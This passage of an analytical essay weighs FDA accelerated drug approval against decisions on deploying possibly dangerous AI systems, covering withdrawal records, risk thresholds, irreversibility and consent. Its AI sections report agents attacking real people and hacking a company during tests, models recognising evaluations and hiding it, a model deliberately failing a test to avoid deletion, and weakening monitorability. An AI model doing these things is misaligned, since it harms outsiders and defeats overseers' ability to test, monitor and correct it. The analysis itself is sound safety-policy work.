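Accelerated approval would have added many years of life even if it accounted for only a modest share of the fall in AIDS deaths. About 12,600 fewer people died of AIDS in 1996 than in 1995. If accelerated approval prevented a quarter of those deaths, and each survivor gained the eight years in the NIH model, the benefit would be about 25,000 life-years, a third of what Medicare patients gained from all 90 cancer approvals. The quarter is only an illustration, and people so near death would probably have gained less than the average patient.

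With imatinib, the answer depends on how much evidence the FDA would otherwise have required. In December 2002, it extended the approval to newly diagnosed adults based on the large trial. If it had waited until then to approve the drug at all, patients would have waited another 19 months for it. Nearly 5,000 Americans were diagnosed with the disease each year and most died within five years, so several thousand people would have died during the wait, though imatinib could not have saved all of them.

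Nivolumab's contribution is probably smaller than Naci and colleagues' method implies. They compared it with the comparison treatments from its trials for as long as its accelerated approval lasted. But pembrolizumab, which works in the same way, had regular approval for the same group of melanoma patients from December 2015. For more than three years after that, many patients who took nivolumab could have taken pembrolizumab instead. Pemetrexed's contribution is also doubtful. Its accelerated approval ran from June 2018 to January 2019, but the FDA fully approved pembrolizumab for the same three-drug combination in August 2018.

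Companies may also overstate the time saved. In ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from a US institute that assesses the value of medicines, Merck credits accelerated approval with making pembrolizumab available about three years sooner. The gap between accelerated and regular approval for the drug's first use was 15 months. Merck may be assuming that the trials would have taken longer under the ordinary rules, but nobody can check that directly.

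Much of the benefit from early access came soon after approval. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life-year fell by about a third, to $178,728, so spending on later months added less life per dollar.

### Betting on many drugs at once

Half of the 90 approvals did not lengthen lives, but the total gain in life-years was large. Patients with advanced cancer often have only months to lose if a drug fails but may gain years if it works well, so a few successes can outweigh many failures. Even excluding the three most valuable approvals, the rest added about 24,000 life-years. That figure does not account for the side effects that patients suffered from drugs that did nothing for them.

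If the FDA had granted just ten of the 90 approvals, chosen at random, it would have had a 70 percent chance of missing all three of the most valuable ones. The positive average result therefore applies to a policy of approving many drugs, and someone deciding on a single launch cannot count on it.

The FDA does not have to choose drugs at random, however. Imatinib's early results far exceeded expectations, and if other exceptional drugs also stand out early, the agency could demand stronger early results without losing most of the benefit. Approving a few weak drugs would also matter less if companies tested them quickly and the failures soon left the market.

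## Were drugs approved early tested afterwards, and withdrawn when they failed?

Companies eventually tested most of the cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, but many trials finished late, and the FDA made some approvals permanent without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In the medical journal JAMA in 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff identified 129 accelerated approvals for cancer between 2013 and 2023, covering 59 drugs. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 46 of these approvals dated from 2013 to 2017, which gave companies at least five years to complete a confirmatory trial.

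Trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for 20 of 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs (43 percent). Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63 percent) to regular approval (Hayes, 2024, *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*).

| Outcome by mid-2023 | Approvals | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 | 15% |
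| Converted, with longer survival only | 7 | 15% |
| Converted, with better quality of life only | 6 | 13% |
| Converted, with neither shown | 9 | 20% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still under accelerated approval, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

More drugs won regular approval than showed these benefits because the FDA also accepts other evidence. The most common alternative is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Liu and colleagues found that 19 of the 48 conversions to regular approval in their full sample relied on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival or a similar measure. Seven relied on how many patients' cancers responded to the drug, which is the usual basis for accelerated approval. The FDA converted the last, pembrolizumab for advanced bladder and urinary tract cancer, even though the confirmatory trial had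 failed, according to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*.

None of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on response rates, compared with seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023. Some of the seven are easy to defend. Two were for chronic myeloid leukaemia, where patients now live so long that a survival trial could take more than a decade. Others were for cancers with a rare mutation, where a company might struggle to recruit enough patients for a randomised trial. But response rates leave out side effects, as Cliff points out, so they cannot show whether patients are better off overall.

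The 43 percent figure includes the seven unresolved approvals as unproven, so it is not a final success rate. About half of the 39 with a final decision had shown a benefit, and longer follow-up might reveal more. The record may also have improved. OncLive reports that 14 percent of cancer drugs with accelerated approval from 2008 to 2012 later showed longer survival. The share was 30 percent among the drugs Liu and colleagues examined, although the two figures come from different studies.

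Many confirmatory trials also tested the drug in different patients. Only 18 of the 48 conversions were for the same use as the original approval, and another 18 were for an earlier stage of treatment. Companies have good reasons to test a drug at an earlier stage, because healthier patients may benefit more and the market is larger. But if such a trial fails, doctors still do not know whether the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

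### How long did the answers take?

Among the approvals from 2013 to 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. The study's design probably exaggerates the improvement in withdrawal times. Liu and colleagues stopped following the drugs in mid-2023, so they could follow a drug approved in early 2013 for ten years but one approved in late 2017 for less than six. The same limit would make conversions look faster too, so the slowdown in conversions is probably real. Both trends are based on few drugs, with only ten withdrawals in the whole group.

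Follow-up tests tend to produce results sooner for good drugs. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 early cancer approvals that the FDA granted between 1992 and 2022 and had converted to full approval by August 2024. The median wait for conversion was 3.1 years, but waits varied considerably.

| Feature of the drug or trial | Median years to regular approval, if yes | If no |
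|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial under way at accelerated approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Confirmatory trial showed a large overall benefit | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| First trial showed only a small benefit | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Label carried the FDA's most serious safety warning | 4.6 | 2.9 |

A large effect shows up in a trial sooner than a small one, and a company with a strong result has good reason to submit it quickly. Tibau and colleagues therefore advise patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign. The figures leave out 34 approvals that were still unresolved, some of which may take much longer to resolve.

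Accelerated drug approvals for conditions other than cancer were rarely withdrawn when confirmatory trials failed. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers such approvals from 1992 to 2018. Confirmatory trials failed for eight of them, but only one, for an antibiotic, was withdrawn because of the failed trial, more than 11 years after it was granted. Three of the others became regular approvals because other trials succeeded.

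### Could the FDA have spotted the failures earlier?

If weak drugs look weak from the start, the FDA could avoid many failures by demanding better early results. In a second study, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025), Tibau, Cliff and colleagues compared the 102 conversions with 31 withdrawals. They scored each drug's first trial on a European scale that combines the size of the benefit with side effects and quality of life. Two-thirds of the trials scored low. After adjustment for other trial features, low-scoring drugs had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal, although with so few withdrawals the true figure could plausibly be from 1.5 to 14.

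The early score is still a poor basis for refusing drugs outright. Together, the two studies' counts imply that 86 of the resolved approvals had low scores, of which 24 ended in withdrawal and 62 in regular approval. Refusing all 86 would have prevented most of the failures, but it would also have delayed the 62 that the FDA later judged good enough to keep. It is unclear how much patients would have lost, since regular approval does not always mean that a drug lengthens or improves life.

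Drugs that targeted a specific genetic mutation were less likely to fail, as were those the FDA had identified as possible breakthroughs. Drugs whose confirmatory trials were already under way also seemed less likely to fail, but this link disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Starting a confirmatory trial early seems to produce a result sooner without making a favourable result more likely.

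### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. According to RAPS, the FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011 based on a trial in which 463 women received either the drug or a placebo. This was better evidence than most cancer drugs approved this way had, because their trials had no comparison group. The FDA required a second trial, PROLONG, which found no benefit.

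In 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. The FDA withdrew approval of the drug and its generic versions on 6 April 2023, according to MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*. Doctors could therefore still prescribe it to women for more than two years after the FDA proposed this, and for about 12 years in all.

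### Aducanumab

The FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, in June 2021. The surrogate was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 after an early analysis predicted that both would fail. A fuller analysis later suggested that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial, but the other showed no benefit. Before the approval, the FDA's outside advisers had judged the evidence inadequate.

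The agency gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial, so patients might have taken aducanumab for nine years before anyone knew whether it helped them. In 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab, saying it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's products. It also said it would end the confirmatory trial, which left unanswered whether the drug helped patients.

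### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles and mostly affects boys. A single infusion uses a virus to carry a gene into patients' cells. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk. The confirmatory trial was already running, and its result came in October. Carey (2023) reported in *Sarepta sinks as Elevidys misses DMD endpoint in confirmatory trial* that the treatment, which cost $3.2 million, had missed the trial's main goal but improved some secondary measures.

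The FDA did not withdraw Elevidys. Less than a year after first approving the drug, the agency gave it regular approval for patients who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not, according to NeurologyLive (2025).

Two boys in the second group then died of acute liver failure. The manufacturer, Sarepta, announced the first death in March 2025 and the second in June, when it stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that a third death became public in July, that of a 51-year-old man in an early trial of another Sarepta gene therapy. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) notes that both therapies use the same type of virus.

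On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to suspend all distribution of Elevidys and halted trials of the company's related therapies. Sarepta at first refused, but agreed the following Monday, citing its need for a good working relationship with the regulator, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. The FDA later recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, and Sarepta had done so by the end of the month. Investigators had concluded that the treatment did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

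In November 2025 the FDA removed patients who cannot walk from Elevidys's approval and added its most serious type of warning, for liver failure. It also ordered a safety study that will follow 200 patients for at least a year after treatment. Elevidys was still on the market in July 2026, but its sales were declining (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*). Sarepta hopes to regain approval for patients who cannot walk. Muscular Dystrophy News' *MDA 2026* describes a trial in about 25 such patients, which will test whether a drug that suppresses the immune system can prevent the liver damage.

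Sarepta is also seeking regular approval for two older Duchenne drugs, Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53, even though their confirmatory trial missed its main goal in November 2025. According to the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), the company says patients did better when it excluded those whose treatment overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, many of whom missed doses. That may be true, but choosing which patients to exclude after a trial has failed makes a chance result more likely. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) announced in August 2026 that the FDA had accepted the applications for review.

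### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress responded to late trials and slow withdrawals by passing the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Companies must report on their progress every six months. If a trial fails, or a company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can use a quicker withdrawal procedure. The company can still appeal in writing and meet senior officials, but it no longer gets the kind of formal hearing that kept Makena on the market.

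The FDA first used the new withdrawal procedure in February 2024, against Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The case is weak evidence of how the law would work against a company determined to keep selling its drug, because Pepaxto's maker had already stopped marketing it in the US in 2021.

There is little other evidence yet of the law's effect. Withdrawals had become more common before it passed, and 24 of the 31 cancer withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues studied were in the five years to August 2024. Liu and colleagues' data end only months after the law took effect, so the law cannot explain most of the faster withdrawals they found.

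The difference between 2.8 and 5.6 years in the table above is the best reason to expect an improvement, but the law may not save that much time. Companies may start trials early for the drugs they believe in most, and those trials would probably have finished sooner anyway. Four-fifths of the converted drugs already had a trial under way at approval, so the new power can speed up only a minority of cases.

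### The case for the programme

Defenders of accelerated approval point to the time it saves. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate by Mehta and Pazdur, two FDA cancer specialists, that important drugs have reached patients about three years sooner. That is close to the median gap between accelerated and regular approval. The estimate may overstate the time saved for the best drugs, since those that lengthened survival had a median gap of only 2.2 years. Even so, patients with advanced cancer often have less than two years to live.

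Mehta and Pazdur also argue that a drug can work even if it fails a trial. Romidepsin, for example, lost its approval for a group of rare lymphomas after a confirmatory trial found no benefit, but it seems to help patients with one subtype, whom the trial did not specifically target. Withdrawing every drug that fails a trial would therefore deprive some patients of a treatment that works for them. The argument is weaker when the company chose the trial's design, because patients then suffer for the company's choice.

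We should also expect some withdrawals. Under Montazerhodjat and Lo's threshold for pancreatic cancer, about 22 percent of approved drugs would be useless. Of the cancer approvals with a final outcome, 23 percent ended in withdrawal. A regulator that never had to withdraw a drug would probably be making dying patients wait too long. But the share of useless drugs could be higher than 23 percent, because nearly a third of the conversions in Liu and colleagues' older group were granted without proof that the drug helped patients live longer or better.

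Even the programme's critics mostly want to keep it. Liu told Hayes that giving patients access to drugs for unmet needs was good, and that the problems were the long delays and the doubts that often remained after the trials.

### When does permission on a promise work?

A regulator is most likely to find out whether a drug works if the confirmatory trial is already under way when it approves the drug. By then the company has committed money to the trial, and patients have joined before they could get the drug from their own doctors. Among the cancer drugs that failed, withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the trial had begun before approval and 7.3 years if it had not. Tibau and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require companies to finish recruiting patients for the trial before approval.

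A deadline also helps if it is reasonably short and the company is penalised for missing it. Aducanumab's deadline was nine years after approval. In Europe, regulators set due dates for the missing evidence when they grant a similar conditional approval. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* reports that a final decision took a median of 4.5 years, about half a year longer than the median due date, and that 14 of 26 cancer medicines still had only conditional approval in March 2025. In the US, an accelerated approval continues until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it, even if the trial is late, so a company that expects bad results benefits from delay. Tibau and colleagues propose linking insurers' payments to the trial deadlines, which would give companies a reason to finish their trials even if the FDA did nothing.

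Someone must also be able and willing to revoke the permission. Most companies with failed cancer drugs have withdrawn them voluntarily after talks with the FDA, and by 2025 only two cases had needed a formal hearing or appeal. Companies that need the agency's goodwill for their other products have a reason to cooperate, as Sarepta eventually did. But under the old rules a company could hold out for a long time, as Makena's manufacturer did. Once the FDA grants regular approval, it also has much less power to make companies finish further trials or to remove the drug.

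The power to revoke an approval is of little use unless the regulator decides in advance which result would count as failure. A trial of Elevidys was already under way when the drug was approved, and it produced results within months. They were disappointing, but the FDA looked at the secondary measures and widened the approval to include the patients who later died. It is hard for a regulator to set a standard for failure after seeing the results, when it is under pressure from desperate families and a company with a great deal to lose.

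Withdrawing approval also protects only people who have not yet taken the drug. A woman could stop her Makena injections, but doctors cannot remove Elevidys from a boy who has already received it, so more of the testing has to come before approval when a treatment is harder to reverse.

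## Where does the comparison between a drug and an AI system break down?

Regulators can tolerate approving some useless cancer drugs because these seldom kill many patients and don't affect people who never took them. A failed AI system might kill everyone, including people who never used it.

### When a mistake is fatal

Montazerhodjat and Lo's drug-approval model sets a lenient standard for pancreatic cancer drugs because going without a drug that works does about ten times as much harm as taking a useless one. They do not consider a drug that kills everyone it fails to help, but their formulas also cover that case. The table below raises the harm of a false approval from 0.07 to 0.35 and then to 1, the value for death, and keeps their other assumptions, including even odds that the drug works and the same harm from each delay. When a false approval is fatal, going without a drug that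 works does only 0.71 times as much harm as a false approval, about the same ratio as in their original figures for diabetes and prostate cancer.

| Harm of a false approval, per patient | Approve if the chance that the drug works is above | Best false-approval rate, 22,670 patients | Best false-approval rate, very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (original) | 9% | 27.9% | 24% |
| 0.35 | 33% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
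| 1 (death) | 58% | 2.9% | 1.2% |

For the roughly 22,670 Americans with pancreatic cancer in the model's data, the best false-approval rate drops almost to the conventional 2.5 percent, so the model supports a much higher rate for dying patients only if mistakes are mild. In a very large population, the best rate is about half the conventional rate. Larger trials are worth running for a population that size, because the harm to people in the trial is small compared with the harm of a wrong decision.

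These rates also assume that somebody can run a trial. For a drug that might be lethal and a disease with 22,670 patients, the best trial has about 1,650 people in each group. If the drug were lethal, the trial would kill the 1,650 who took it, 7 percent of everyone with the disease, and spare the rest. If an AI system might kill everyone, nobody can test it on 7 percent of humanity first. Without a trial, the regulator has only the 58 percent threshold to go by, and a drug with a 50 percent chance of working would not meet it.

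That threshold may still look reckless, since it allows a 42 percent chance of killing every patient. It makes some sense for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly anyway, but most of the people an AI system might kill are not dying. If we treat ordinary mortality as the disease, it kills about 0.76 percent of people a year, so its severity, ignoring disability, is 0.0076. A regulator using the same rule should approve an AI system only if the chance of a fatal failure is below about 0.75 percent. With a trial, the best false-approval rate would be about 0.01 percent.

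Bostrom could reply that this severity figure leaves out most of what success would bring, but including it would not change the limit on acceptable risk if a safe system were certain to arrive a year later. Someone who dies just before a successful deployment might lose 1,400 years of life instead of 40, but the people killed by a failed launch would lose those 1,400 years too. Both losses grow by the same factor, so the limit stays at about 0.76 percent. It rises if the safer system is further away or less certain to arrive, and returns to the 97 percent of Bostrom's simplest model if none will ever arrive. On the person-affecting view, the possibility of a fatal error therefore rules out large risks only if people can expect a better chance later.

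Häggström calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat this as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. On the person-affecting view, the figure supports the case for deployment. Ordinary causes kill 8,000 people in a little over an hour, so if a system would end those deaths, deploying it two hours sooner would justify a one-in-a-million risk. The expected deaths from a 10 percent risk, by contrast, equal about 13 years of ordinary deaths.

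### One bet for everyone

Suppose a regulator approves 100 drugs, each for a different million people, and each drug independently has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone who takes it. On average, ten million of the 100 million patients die, and there is practically no chance that they all do. An AI launch with a deployment risk of 10 percent kills the same share of people on average, but it kills either everyone or nobody.

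For someone who cares only about their own survival, the drug and the AI launch are equally dangerous. This is a good defense of the comparison on the person-affecting view, which justifies the largest risks. It is less persuasive to people who want their children or their work to outlive them. It fails on the impersonal view, because only the AI launch could end the human future.

Even a purely selfish person has a reason to prefer the drugs, because people can learn from separate failures. If the first thousand patients on one drug died, doctors would stop prescribing it, and far fewer than ten million people would die. Researchers could compare the dead with patients who had not taken the drug, find out what went wrong, and check the other 99 drugs for the same fault. Patients can also switch to another treatment when a confirmatory trial fails. If launching an AI system killed everyone,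 nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

There may be no earlier failures to learn from either, so people have to judge such a bet largely by theory. Häggström describes a precedent from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the risk and found it very unlikely, but in their report they called further work "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in July 1945 without settling the matter. The physicists were right, but at the time they had only a calculation to rely on.

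Releasing many AI systems does not spread the risk the way approving many drugs does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from AI development. He puts his own at 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or 49 percent. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.06 percent.

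This calculation probably exaggerates how fast the risk adds up, because real releases are not independent. If one model does no harm, a slightly stronger one built the same way is probably less dangerous than people had feared. But a good drug keeps helping patients after another drug fails, whereas a single fatal AI release would also end the benefits of every earlier successful one.

### Can anyone take it back?

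The drug comparison also fits some ways of releasing an AI system better than others. Many companies host their models, meaning they run them on servers they control and customers send requests to those servers. A company can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, much faster than the FDA managed to remove Makena.

Two incidents in 2026 followed roughly the pattern that accelerated approval is supposed to follow when a drug fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, sometimes as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real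 time. By October it could resume most of its testing. In the other incident, an agent being tested by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

People survived these failures, noticed them and changed their procedures. But an off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time to use it. In both cases the agents had already acted against outsiders by the time people noticed, and the hack took OpenAI by surprise.

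Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model. The developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall the others, and users can retrain theirs to remove the safeguards. The nearest medical case is Elevidys, which doctors cannot reverse, but the FDA could at least ask its manufacturer to stop supplying new patients. Nobody can reliably stop new people from using published weights. If the harm such a model could do is limited, the comparison with drugs still applies to the decision to release it, but the developer has to do nearly all the safety testing beforehand.

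A system that people could no longer control would be even harder to withdraw. It might copy itself to other computers or prevent anyone from shutting it down, so its developer might be unable to withdraw it even while hosting it. The comparison with drug withdrawals fails completely in this case. This case also matters most to the argument from background risk, because a system able to end ageing or prevent wars would probably have to be extremely capable, and such a system would be the hardest to switch off if its goals were wrong.

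Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report also distinguishes several kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that, when its own staff use the models, it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from either kind of threat if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts. It considers prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment affects everything a model does and nobody has found it, but it argues that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to exist.

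Bostrom's surgical analogy shows that an irreversible risk can be worth taking. Doctors operate even though a patient who dies on the table cannot go back and choose medication. But surgeons know the odds only because earlier patients had the operation, and some of them died. We would have no such record for a superintelligence, because the first deployment would put everyone at risk.

### Safety tests as surrogate endpoints

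Before releasing a model, developers test whether it behaves safely in an artificial setting, because finding out how it behaves with real power would be too dangerous. Like surrogate endpoints in drug trials, such as tumour shrinkage, these tests are useful only if they predict what would happen in the real setting.

Surrogate measures often mislead doctors. Many cancer drugs, for example, have shrunk tumours without lengthening lives. Safety tests have a further problem that tumour scans do not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until its release. Apollo expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

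Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines how well people can monitor the latest models. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

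A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure whether the suspicion affected behaviour by having an investigator examine the model's internal workings during simulated conversations and tasks. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in between 32 and 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. The post complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results.

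Reading a model's written reasoning does not solve the problem. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The model before it identified tests 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. IAPS also describes a model that worked out all the right answers to a test, then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion.

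If an AI model can recognise a safety test, passing the test could be much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a test catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 percent. But suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test then catches only 18 percent of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Real models may not behave this way so consistently, but a developer who ignored the possibility would be far too confident.

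Awareness does not always improve a model's behaviour, though. After Claude Mythos 5, one of the agents in AISI's cybersecurity incident, attempted an attack on real people, AISI investigated why by recreating the situation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Developers may learn much less about a model from a passed test than from a failed one.

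Training makes a passing score even harder to interpret. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to take control from people. Nobody can yet show that alignment tests predict how a superintelligence would behave, because no superintelligence has been tested and then deployed.

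Outside reviewers have found the existing evidence weak even for current models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

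This is a little like judging a drug safe because the dose is small. The conclusion may be correct, but it offers little reassurance about the next, larger dose, and an AI system that could remove most background risk would be a very large dose. METR's review was also much more limited than a drug regulator's. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact their findings. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

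Approving a drug on a surrogate is tolerable partly because a confirmatory trial follows. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to watch what a model does after its release, and this is becoming harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's account, found that many properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. One is models' need to write out long reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for harmful behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

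### Gradual deployment and the cost of waiting

Drug regulators also decide with incomplete evidence. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) note that people often learn about a drug's risks only once it is on the market. They argue that the FDA puts too much weight on the harm from drugs it approves and too little on the harm from drugs it holds back, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by demanding proof that only widespread use can provide.

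Gradual deployment can provide some of that proof. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which began with safety drivers in a limited part of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were simple and the weather predictable. Driving on real roads gave the company data that simulators could not. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. Skorburg considers today's AI agents almost the opposite, because companies release them with impressive abilities but much less reliability.

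Releasing a system in stages is the best reply to the problem of evidence, and it largely works for hosted models of limited ability. Each stage is like a small trial, and people can stop after a bad result. The method is less reliable for a system that might become uncontrollable. There is no reason to expect a self-driving taxi that drives safely in Phoenix to drive differently once there are thousands more like it. But a misaligned AI system might behave well while people can still shut it down and badly once they cannot, so a long safe record at the earlier stages would not show that the last one is safe.

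Advocates of early deployment can also rightly point out that waiting is irreversible for the people who die in the meantime, so more testing is not always better. But because people can end a delay at any time and cannot undo a fatal launch, a delay is worthwhile if they learn enough from it.

Even a poor test can be worth a year's wait when the risk is high. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being fatal, and a year of testing would catch a fatal fault 18 percent of the time (the figure from the earlier calculation), in time for developers to repair it. The test would lower deployment risk by 1.8 percentage points, more than the 0.76 percent of people who die during the year. If the initial risk were 2 percent, the same test would lower it by only 0.36 points, too little to justify the wait on the person-affecting view. A test that caught half of all fatal faults would lower that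 2 percent risk by one point, enough to justify the year.

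## Who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone?

A dying patient who takes an unproven drug risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence may risk everyone's. Medicine requires the patient's informed consent. Doctors must explain what they propose to do, its risks and likely benefits, and the alternatives. The patient must be capable of understanding this, must decide without pressure, and can refuse or leave a trial at any time. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would almost certainly save their life. By that standard, showing that deployment would raise people's life expectancy is not enough to justify it.

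Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline. Häggström contrasts the driver, who asks first, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people it might endanger.

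Häggström does not require everyone to agree, because giving each person a veto would stop every project that affects many people, and would have prevented much of the technology that made the world richer. Without a veto, however, some people bear risks they never accepted, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, Häggström suggests the support of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. No existing institution could hold such a vote, and a majority would still be risking the lives of those who voted against.

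He also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. When a forum reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision, as it would inform a surgical patient. Bostrom expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it gives nobody the authority to act on the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide, and that, judging by their careers, they have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also make them feel that they have no choice.

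### Risks that governments impose

Governments routinely expose people to danger without asking each of them. They build roads, license chemical plants and let aircraft fly over cities. A defender of early deployment could argue that an elected government may approve an AI launch in the same way.

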